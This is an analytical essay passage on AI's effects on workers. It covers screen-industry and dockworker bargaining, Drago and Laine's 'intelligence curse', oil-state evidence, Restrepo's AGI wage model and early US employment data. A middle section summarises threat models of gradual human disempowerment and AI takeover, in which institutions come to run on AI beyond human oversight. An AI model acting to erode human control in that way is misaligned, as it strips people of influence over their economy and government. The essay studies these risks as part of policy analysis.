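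SAG-AFTRA was expected to seek a similar payment for film and television in 2026, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that the studios would not consider it because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios instead agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value" compared with both an actor and an actor's digital replica. The contract does not define this phrase.

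SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, explained in *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, an episode of America's Work Force Union Podcast, that a studio wanting to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and then bargain for about 26 days. If the studio goes ahead without agreement, an arbitrator can award more than an actor would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the delay and the risk to deter studios. That is plausible for a production with a fixed shooting schedule, but much will depend on how arbitrators interpret the undefined phrase.

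The 2026 contract also bars studios from using an actor's digital replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists this among a dozen smaller AI terms, but it may be the most important for the union's bargaining power. Without it, studios could keep filming with replicas of striking actors. The clause covers only replicas, so synthetics could still weaken a strike if audiences accepted them.

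### What changed in 2026

The writers reached a deal in three weeks without striking. It kept the 2023 AI terms and added a requirement that companies notify the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment to writers. The actors won a similar clause. Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, describes the writers' AI terms as a matter of transparency, notice and monitoring. That seems fair, since the guild has no right to stop a licence.

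TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reported that the studios refused to set a payment because none of them was about to sign such a licence. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had recently ended when OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora. The studios had made a similar argument in 2023, saying it was too early to deal with AI and proposing to wait until 2026. Waiting benefits employers because they can decline to set terms while a technology is hypothetical, and a strike costs them less once the technology works well.

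The writers were more concerned about their health plan, which had lost $122 million of its reserves in two years, partly because studios were making fewer programmes and employing fewer writers. The companies agreed to pay in a projected $280 million more in return for a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. According to the WGA (2026), 90 per cent of voters approved. The actors approved their own four-year deal with 91.4 per cent of the vote, according to Screen Daily. Their minimum pay will rise by 3 per cent a year, compared with 7, 4 and 3.5 per cent in the contract that ended the 2023 strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

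### Two bargains on the docks

West Coast dockworkers made a very different bargain in 1960. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had work rules that capped the weight of each load, fixed the size of work gangs and made members handle cargo again after truck drivers had stacked it. The agreement, reproduced in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), removed these restrictions so that employers could change working methods and use labour-saving machines. The parties said employers would be "relieved of the use of unnecessary men", as quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*.

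In return, employers agreed to pay $27.5 million over five and a half years into a fund for fully registered longshoremen who lost work. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* puts the employers' savings between 1960 and 1966 at about $200 million, so the fund came to roughly 14 per cent of that. The men also got wage rises and better pensions. The union's leader, Harry Bridges, had concluded that the union could delay mechanization only for so long, so he gave up the work rules while employers would still pay for the change.

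Air Freight News gives figures for the following decade from a book by Lincoln Fairley, a former ILWU research director.

| Registered dockworkers | 1960 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast | 16,002 | 14,381 | −10% |
| East and Gulf coasts | 27,998 | 18,197 | −35% |

The smaller loss in the West cannot be credited to the agreement alone, because container traffic through West Coast ports grew from 494,000 tons to 8.7 million over the same years, and the extra cargo kept many people employed. New York dockworkers also made a bargain in the 1960s, accepting smaller gangs in return for a guaranteed income, so the East Coast does not show what would have happened without a deal. The agreement did not create the West Coast's higher pay either. Its dockworkers' day-shift earnings were already $1.62 higher than those on the other coasts in 1960, and were $1.72 higher in 1970.

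The agreement protected existing dockworkers. Employers guaranteed their jobs and could shrink the workforce by not replacing men who retired. This was still displacement, but it fell on people who might otherwise have become dockworkers and who had no vote on the deal.

In 2008 the ILWU accepted the employers' right to automate terminals in exchange for its members getting the work of maintaining and repairing the new equipment. When a Los Angeles branch tried to block a terminal's automation in 2019 by appealing against its permit, the employers quoted the contract in the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners* (2019), pointing out that the union had agreed in writing that robots would replace some equipment operators.

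The East Coast's International Longshoremen's Association kept more control. About 45,000 of its members struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work after winning a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, which would take top hourly pay from $39 to $63. The truce depended on reaching a deal about automation by mid-January, and Fortune (2025) reported that the two sides reached one a week before the deadline. The contract bars employers from introducing fully automated terminals or equipment before it ends in September 2030, according to Supply Chain Dive (2025). Nearly 99 per cent of voting members approved it, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025).

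Employers can still introduce semi-automated cranes, but must add one job for each, including cranes they already have. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* notes that this is less labour than the same cranes would need without the technology, and that in New Jersey the new jobs will be in maintenance. The Port of Virginia, which has 116 such cranes, plans to buy 36 more. The union has therefore slowed but not stopped the loss of work per container, and total employment will again depend heavily on cargo volume.

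Acemoglu and Restrepo worried that unions that only raise pay give employers more reason to automate. Adding jobs to each crane is one way to avoid this, because a machine saves an employer less money if the employer must also hire a worker for it.

### Workers who are easier to replace

Most people whose work generative AI can do have no comparable leverage. If call-centre staff strike, their employer can send the calls to another city or country, or to a chatbot. The union at the Commonwealth Bank won because the chatbot could not handle the calls, rather than because staff threatened to strike. Graduates whom firms have stopped hiring have no employer to strike against. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges unions to organise the sectors where exposure to AI is highest and membership is lowest, but only about 6 per cent of American private-sector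 workers belong to a union.

Freelancers are in an even weaker position. The business author Dror Poleg writes in *AI is not a tool* that a dissatisfied client on a matching platform such as Upwork has twenty other people one click away. American competition law also generally treats self-employed people who agree on prices as a cartel, so they cannot legally bargain collectively as the screenwriters do.

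Poleg argues that employers create this interchangeability on purpose, and his clearest example is the early film studios. They kept actors' names off posters so that audiences could not ask for a particular performer, which made it hard for any performer to demand much more money. Once people recognised Florence Lawrence and Mary Pickford, a film without them was worth less, and studios had to pay for their names. Studios later reduced actors' leverage again by building franchises around characters they owned, such as Spider-Man, because they can change the actor if audiences come to see the character.

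The early studios may have had other reasons for leaving names out, since screen credits were not yet customary and some stage actors did not want people to know they worked in films, but the effect on pay was the same. A synthetic performer would extend the franchise strategy, because the company could own both the character and the face. The writers' credit rules, by contrast, keep a person's name on a script that began as an AI draft, which preserves the reputation that the writer's next fee depends on.

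### Proposals to change the law

Several American think tanks responded in 2026 with plans to give more workers the kind of leverage that the screenwriters and dockworkers have. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, recommends measures such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. The bill would stop employers from permanently replacing strikers, fine those who retaliate against union organisers and let many people now classed as self-employed join a union. The institute's earlier plan, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, also suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI.

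Most of this agenda is older than generative AI. Bivens and Zipperer, of the same institute, would see that as a strength, since they blame policy more than technology. But a union in one company can do little about a non-union competitor. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* makes the related point that high union membership is not always enough to protect jobs when technology changes.

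Under sectoral bargaining, unions negotiate with many employers at once and the result covers every workplace in an industry or region, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* explains. Film and the ports already come close, but American law mostly organises bargaining workplace by workplace, and federal rules prevent states from setting up their own systems for private employers. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, Patrick Oakford proposes that Congress make a narrow exception to those rules so that states can experiment with multi-employer bargaining over AI and related technologies.

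Oakford also recommends industry standard boards. PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards* describes these as public bodies that would set binding minimum pay and oversee the use of technology across an occupation, for example among nursing assistants. A board could cover call-centre workers who have never had a union. But it would depend on the state government that set it up, and its worker members could not call a strike if employers outvoted them.

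*Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, a primer by Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto from the research institute Data & Society, focuses on how employers justify paying less. It describes companies training AI on workers' knowledge and then using the result to redefine the job as less skilled, which it calls "occupational erosion". It objects to calls for reskilling because they leave existing inequalities of race, sex and class in place. It also calls for more research on workers' experiences that unions can use in organising and bargaining. The primer is more helpful for deciding what a contract should cover than for getting employers to sign one.

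### Bargaining over data

Workers whom an employer can replace may still have information that AI companies need. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and others negotiate as groups over the use of their information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. AI makes it easier to extract value from public information, and most of that value goes to firms with enough capital to exploit it. If producers earn too little, they will eventually publish less or keep more secret.

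A numerical example shows why publishers would need to act together. Suppose ten publishers each own an archive. A model trained on all ten archives would earn an AI company 100, and a model trained on any nine would earn 98. A publisher who negotiates alone can therefore withhold only 2 of the company's earnings. If the publisher and the company split that equally, the publisher gets 1, and the ten publishers get 10 in total. If the publishers negotiate as a group, and the company has no other data, they can withhold all 100, and an equal split gives them 50.

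The group's bargaining power depends on how much of the supply it controls. If one publisher stayed outside and the company could earn 80 from that publisher's archive alone, the other nine could withhold only 20. AI companies have also already copied a great deal of what people wrote before 2023. Vincent and colleagues therefore want producers to block unauthorised copying, and trusted organisations to hold members' data and negotiate its use. They also ask competition authorities to confirm that such groups are legal, and researchers to estimate more accurately how much each source contributes to a model.

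They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and governments find it hard to coordinate. They also don't expect freely available models to solve the problem, since making money from them still takes capital. They concede in a footnote that organised labour could itself become a harmful cartel.

The plan suits people who own what they produce and will keep producing it. It would have done less for Kathryn Sullivan at the Commonwealth Bank, because employers usually own what their staff write at work. Employees would have to negotiate a claim on the data they create into their employment contracts, which takes bargaining power that many of them lack.

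### Objections to bargaining over machines

One complaint is that these contracts protect insiders. The 1960 fund covered fully registered men, and Crabtree-Ireland warns non-union performers that SAG-AFTRA's AI terms do nothing for them. Even members can lose health coverage when work is scarce. From July 2027 a screenwriter will have to earn $53,773 a year to qualify for the health plan, up from $46,759, according to the WGA's summary of the 2026 contract. Sectoral bargaining would partly address the complaint by covering non-members already in the industry, but it would not help people trying to enter an industry that had stopped hiring.

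Critics also say that unions slow down useful technology. The West Coast's old rules are good evidence for this, since paying people to handle the same cargo twice wasted their time and made goods more expensive. A country loses little output by forgoing a so-so technology, but the shipping container was much better than that, and a union that kept it out would have done real harm. The 1960 agreement allowed containers and gave workers part of the gain. A ban on fully automated terminals is harder to defend on these grounds if such terminals turn out to move cargo much more cheaply.

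The unions' hardest problem is that they lose their leverage if employers can do the work without their members. Crabtree-Ireland gave this as a reason for not seeking a complete ban on synthetics. SAG-AFTRA could not enforce a ban against AI companies outside its contracts, and the studios feared losing business to them. Dockworkers are safer from outside competition, because cargo for New York cannot easily land anywhere else, but automated terminals could still replace them. The writers' contract ends in May 2030, the actors' in June and the East Coast dockworkers' in September. By then the employers will have a much better idea of how long they could hold out in a strike.

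## 2025: the argument that most people could become economically unnecessary

In 2025, two groups of writers asked what would follow if the economy no longer needed people's work and almost everyone lost the leverage that dockworkers and screenwriters still had. They worried about more than lost wages. They argued that governments and companies treat people well largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and might stop once that need ended.

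Both arguments concern AI that can do nearly all the work people are paid for, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Losing the reasons to invest in people

In April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays. Their argument has six steps:

1. Governments and companies look after ordinary people mainly because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt.
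2. AI and robots will come to do most jobs better and more cheaply than people.
3. Governments and companies will then get most of their income from AI, and a few AI companies, their suppliers and their home states will control it.
4. Spending on schools, wages and benefits will no longer bring a return, and states that keep it up may fall behind rivals that don't.
5. People without useful work will have little to bargain with, and automated surveillance and weapons will make rebellion harder.
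6. Unless something changes these incentives, governments and companies will stop investing in most people.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Drago and Laine illustrate it with the free meals and laundry that technology companies gave engineers when engineers were scarce. Their example for states begins in the Bronze Age, when a small elite in chariots ruled because bronze was too rare to arm anyone else. Iron was common enough to arm whole infantries, and once rulers depended on massed soldiers, power spread and inequality fell.

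Drago and Laine accept that incentives are only part of the explanation. They also credit Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth, which made it affordable to help the poor, and AI would make it more affordable still. Pensions also fit their argument poorly, because democracies spend heavily on retired people who will never work again, partly because retired people vote. But today's workers pay for those pensions and expect to draw one themselves, and most pensioners earned their claim by working. Someone who had never had a job would have only their vote to support their claim.

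Drago and Laine argue that companies would still have customers if most people lost their incomes, because they could sell to one another, to governments and to the very rich. A café chain would fail when its customers ran out of money, but landowners and energy suppliers would do better than ever, and a billionaire who wanted to settle Mars could keep many factories busy. An economy could probably run this way, but companies might not let it happen. Shops, carmakers and café chains would start out as a large part of the economy, and they would have good reason to lobby for people to have money.

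Governments could also tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Drago and Laine expect the taxes but doubt that governments would share the money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, and they would treat a large rise as a sign that the curse was taking hold. They compare this with Norway, where oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue, Saudi Arabia, where it provides 75 per cent, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where mining provides about a third. However, the source of a government's money evidently doesn't settle how it treats people. Norway and Congo get almost the same share of revenue from these resources, but Norway has one of the highest living standards in the world, while nearly three quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

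Drago and Laine's other doubts about taxation are harder to answer. They point out that AI companies could become as powerful as states, that countries would compete for their investment, and that governments rarely pay benefits to foreigners. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American company's AI would have no vote in the United States, and her own government might have few AI profits to tax.

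### Institutions that run without people

Three months earlier, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, had made a broader argument, also in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
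3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward harmful behaviour, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their profits to change the law.
6. People could therefore lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently and to the point where they could not survive.

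The unintended influence in the second step is easy to overlook. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who have families among the population and can refuse to shoot. When wages are about 60 per cent of income and household spending about 70 per cent, the economy will mostly make things that people want, without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people protects them more than elections do.

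The two arguments differ over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mostly describe a world in which human owners and rulers control AI and no longer need anyone else. In *Gradual Disempowerment* the owners and rulers may lose control as well. A company whose managers check every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide, so managers check less. Ministers ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Each step makes sense for the person taking it, and the AI systems need not be plotting anything. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier essay's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which was rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to manufacturers.

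Spreading ownership more widely would deal with much of the danger if it comes from a small group of owners. It would help less if institutions drift away from human control, because everyone could own an equal share and still have no say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder form of this loss of control relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable while their influence shrinks. In the severe form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

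The case for drift is weaker for owners. Shareholders who can dismiss managers could presumably also replace an AI system that stopped making them money, and they could use other AI systems to check on it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour will be too fast and complex for people to oversee, and that the overall result could get worse even if every system followed its instructions. That could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is. The argument requires far fewer assumptions for people who own little, because losing their jobs would already remove most of their economic influence.

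*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control AI as separate risks. It adds that agreements to share power may be possible only before very capable AI arrives. By that reasoning, people should ask for guarantees while others still need their work.

The most serious objection to both accounts is that people would keep their votes. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for most decisions, and that a government would lose less by ignoring citizens who paid little tax and staffed neither the army nor the civil service. Even redistribution would weaken citizens' political position, because they would depend on state payments while the state depended less on their taxes. In some countries, oil revenue has sustained a similar relationship between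 government and people for decades.

### What happened in oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource rather than from taxes on its people's work. Its rulers therefore have less need to educate workers or persuade taxpayers to cooperate. Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the claim that such countries end up poorer and worse governed than others.

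*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) starts from the enormous differences between oil states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat in power for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while they fell from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil money.

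Oman's government used to spend little on its people. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil production began in the 1960s, gave 75 per cent of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He told British diplomats that they had lost India because "you educated the people". By then he faced a left-wing rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, and in 1968 the rebels declared that they wanted to take over the whole country. A second group began organising young people in the north. After it attacked the army there in 1970, Said's son Qaboos overthrew him with British support.

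Qaboos and the British both thought development would prevent a revolution. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973, and total government spending more than doubled within about a year. Qaboos spent heavily on force as well as welfare, and defence and security still took 45 per cent of a much larger budget in 1975. Oil let him pay for both, and by 1976 his forces had defeated the rebels.

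Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern around the world. They compared oil-rich countries where an organised movement threatened to seize the central government with a statistical estimate of how those countries would have developed without the threat. Over the next 15 years, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than estimated. Separatist movements did not consistently have this effect, perhaps because schools and clinics do little to satisfy people who want their own state. The enrolment result comes from only nine countries. The pattern held for left-wing movements but not clearly for religious or fascist ones.

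This evidence supports only part of Drago and Laine's first step. Qaboos built schools because he feared being overthrown, not because he needed more taxpayers, so people who are economically unnecessary can still get a good deal if they are organised and dangerous. Eibl and Hertog did not test whether oil states whose rulers face no such threat treat people worse than states without oil, so their results cannot establish that there is a curse.

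Norway, the other exception, had no rebels. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine put its public wealth fund at more than $300,000 per citizen. Other established democracies seem to have fared similarly. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries with mixtures of similar countries that had no oil shock. Democracy suffered in the long run in most of them, but not in those that were already highly democratic.

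Drago and Laine cite this study and agree that democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse, though they think few countries are governed as well as Norway. A better reason for caution is that Norway still needs its people. About 70 per cent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, most adults have jobs, and they could bring the country to a halt by striking. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can share a windfall fairly under these conditions, but no country has tried to do so without needing its people.

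### The dispute over the resource curse

Some researchers doubt that oil harms democracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that earlier studies had mostly compared different countries over fairly short periods. Oil producers in the Middle East, for example, might have been undemocratic even without oil. Haber and Menaldo tracked individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. According to a Council on Foreign Relations summary, many versions of their analysis even suggested a "resource blessing".

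Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect had changed over time. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect the profit themselves. When Andersen and Ross allowed for this change in the same data, they found that oil did make autocracies less likely to become democratic from about 1980. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), Ross reviewed the wider research and concluded that oil tends to keep authoritarian governments in power, which is a narrower claim than that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

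The economic half of the resource curse is more doubtful. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) found that countries that made major resource discoveries after 1950 became richer and better educated and had fewer infant deaths, while their democratic institutions weakened. If AI followed this pattern, people would be better off but have less say, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Drago and Laine's prediction that most people could not support themselves is much bleaker than the average record of oil states.

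AI could still be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so sensible rulers eventually try to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people as soldiers, officials and nurses. But in most countries the government owns the oil under its territory, while private companies own most AI. If Andersen and Ross are right about the timing, a lot depends on whether those companies or the state collect the profits.

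### When a revolt is worthwhile

Oman's rulers gave way because they thought they might lose. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson express this calculation as a condition in their 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. If a successful revolt destroys part of a country's income and the rebels take the rest, they gain when the rich's share of income is larger than the share destroyed.

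Suppose total income is 100, of which the rich receive 40 and everyone else receives 60. If a revolt would destroy half of everything and leave the rebels with the remaining 50, they would do better not to revolt. If automation raises the rich's share to 70, everyone else receives 30, so a revolt that leaves them with 50 is worthwhile. The rich can prevent it by handing over 20.

The condition assumes that the revolt succeeds, but automation could make success less likely even as it gives people a stronger motive to revolt. If automated policing cuts the chance of success to one in ten, and failed rebels end up with nothing, rebels can expect only 5 on average. That is less than the 30 they already have, so the rich no longer need to hand over anything.

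Drago and Laine expect roughly this in autocracies. They also argue that concessions won by threats do not last, because a ruler can take them back once the threat has passed. Oman is evidence against that claim. Its left-wing movements had almost vanished by the late 1970s, but the government still pays for generous services. Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. A ruler with reliable automated policing would have less to fear from such opposition.

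Small concessions may also fail. Cordella and Onder (2020) concluded in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that handing over a large share of oil income can prevent conflict, but a small share can trigger it. Paying people directly prevented conflict more effectively than sending the money to local governments. A ruler unsure how well the police would hold up would therefore have reason to pay generously rather than offer a token amount.

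### Pay capped by the cost of computing

Neither *The Intelligence Curse* nor *Gradual Disempowerment* contains a full economic model. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, supplied one for a world with AGI. Pascual Restrepo, now at Yale, had developed the task model of automation with Acemoglu, and here he assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, or compute. A person does one unit of a task in a given time, and AI needs some amount of compute, α, to do the same. So for each task:

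work done = people on the task + (compute on the task ÷ α)

A task with a high α takes a lot of compute to automate. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every task, which means that AI can eventually do all of them. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

He then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods and doing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which he suggests may include hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics, can stay the same size without limiting growth. Compute keeps growing while the number of workers does not, so AI eventually does at least part of all bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

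At that point an employer values a worker for the compute that the worker saves. If *A* is the output that one more unit of compute would produce, a person who does bottleneck work earns *A* × α, where α is the compute needed for the most compute-intensive task in their line of work. People in supplementary jobs that AI has not taken over earn less than the value of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable. This limits pay much as the price of the AI system did in the earlier bargaining example, but pay does not fall to zero, because compute is scarce and has other uses.

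Suppose there are 100 workers, each saves one unit of compute, and each unit of compute produces one unit of output.

| Units of compute | Total output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

Wages never fall in this example. But if every worker went on strike, output would drop by half in the first row and by only 1 per cent in the last, which is what Restrepo means by his title. In the last row, a 1 per cent tax on the income from compute would raise 100, enough to double what workers receive. Supporting everyone would cost the owners very little, but workers could no longer force them to do so by striking.

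The labour share would probably not collapse soon if AI needed as much computing power as a human brain. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. Eight billion brains would have at least 8,000 times the world's AI compute in 2025, which *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts at about 10<sup>22</sup>. If compute doubled every year, it would take 13 to 20 years to match that. However, a program can do accounts without imitating a whole brain. If AI can do a job with far less compute than a brain has, the labour share falls sooner and the cap on pay is lower.

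Restrepo argues that total wages would still be higher than in an economy without AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they would accept jobs elsewhere only if those paid at least as much. This holds only for workers as a group, and only if compute and labour are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also have to outbid data centres for land and energy. Restrepo replies that wages and income from land together would still rise, because people own the land too, though this would do little for people who rent.

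In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question the optimism about wages for other reasons. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but the economy is already partly automated, and going from there to full automation could make workers worse off. They add that owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute. Restrepo's model doesn't include politics, so it cannot rule this out.

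### Comparative advantage, human service and physical work

Economists often answer fears of total automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a person can write one report or cook one meal in a day, and AI needs one unit of compute for the report and two for the meal. The person should cook, because that frees two units of compute instead of one.

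Restrepo accepts that comparative advantage gives people something to do, but argues that it does not let their pay keep up with the economy. As the economy grows, demand for meals exceeds what people can cook, so AI cooks as well, and nobody will pay a human cook more than two units of compute are worth. Comparative advantage does not guarantee that this is enough to live on. Ricardo, who is famous for the principle, also described a farmer who fed horses instead of fifty men.

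People may also prefer some work to come from a human. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which people watch because humans are struggling and winning. Restrepo answers that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI as skilled as the world's best were available at any hour and never tired. This is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want to get better, but much less so for sport or a friend's wedding band.

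A preference for services provided by humans could keep the labour share above zero. If people always spent a tenth of their income on services that only humans could provide, most of that tenth would go to human workers however large the economy became. Thompson and colleagues note that people spend more of their income on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer, which Restrepo's model leaves out. This shift in spending would support the labour share only if people wanted humans to provide these services.

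Drago and Laine object instead that someone has to pay for human workers. Parents may want human teachers, but a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to fund schools. Rich people could still pay for human teachers, musicians and waiters, much as Ricardo hoped that landlords would hire servants. Those workers would have jobs, but their pay would depend on what the rich happened to like.

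A third limit comes from physical work. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that some things that are hard for people, such as mathematics, are fairly easy for machines, while walking and handling objects take enormous amounts of computation. Restrepo treats robots and energy as part of the cost of compute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* instead gives physical tasks their own, much higher cost. If that cost is high enough relative to the available compute, people keep doing essential physical work for a long time and the labour share stays positive. It stays positive permanently only if some of this work is impossible to automate or compute stops growing.

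Compute may grow more slowly than Restrepo assumes. Thompson and colleagues report that the yearly improvement in ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent in 2015–18. The kinds of chips used for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Without further gains in efficiency, spending has to rise in proportion to compute. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

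These limits would give people time, but perhaps not much security. If AI took over office work first, former office workers would compete for the remaining physical jobs, and pay in those jobs could fall well before robots could do them. Fortune (2026) summarized Restrepo's paper as saying that most work is not important enough to automate. Restrepo calls this only a possibility, and it would not be good for pay, since people would keep only the jobs that were not worth the compute needed to automate them.

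How workers experience the change depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects employers to automate gradually and each occupation's pay to adjust smoothly. If compute is plentiful but nobody has worked out how to automate a job, pay in that job can rise while everything around it gets cheaper, then drop suddenly when someone succeeds. High pay in an occupation may therefore mean only that AI cannot do the work yet.

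## 2025–2026: what the data on jobs, pay and ownership show

By 2026, AI can do many office tasks in the American economy, though not every job, as it can in Restrepo's model. Economists have more than three years of data since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The adaptation account and the power account lead to different predictions, and there is now enough data for a first check of both.

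If displacement is mainly a problem of adaptation, people should move out of occupations exposed to AI, training should help those who can't move on their own, and pay should then recover. If it is mainly a problem of power, pay should weaken even where jobs survive, the gains should go to owners, and workers should lose influence over employers and governments. Both could happen at once, to different people.

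### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose clients have over 26 million American employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used ADP's records and reported that employment of workers aged 22–25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones. The estimate allowed for anything that affected a whole firm, such as falling sales.

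In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the study to June of that year, using a simpler comparison. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data throughout, and sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed occupations therefore had 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace. This shortfall has grown from 15 per cent in July 2025 on the same measure. The earlier figure of 16 per cent was calculated differently, so it can't be compared with the 19 per cent to show a trend.

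Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by 4 per cent, which contradicts the claim that AI had already caused mass unemployment. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them. Where people used it more to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers.

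These figures give the adaptation account some support. The two most exposed occupational groups accounted for 57 per cent of young workers' jobs at the start, so their decline reduced this age group's total employment by about 6 per cent. Growth in other occupations offset most of that, and the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Many young people evidently found different work. The records do not show whether they would have preferred the jobs that had gone, or whether those jobs would have led to better ones. The gap has also kept widening for more than three years, which suggests the loss may not be temporary.

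### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms soon began cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. Either change could have hurt the same young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways.

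| Allowing for | Employment change, ages 22–25, most exposed fifth of occupations relative to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% |
| Remote work | −15% |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9% |
| All three | −8% |

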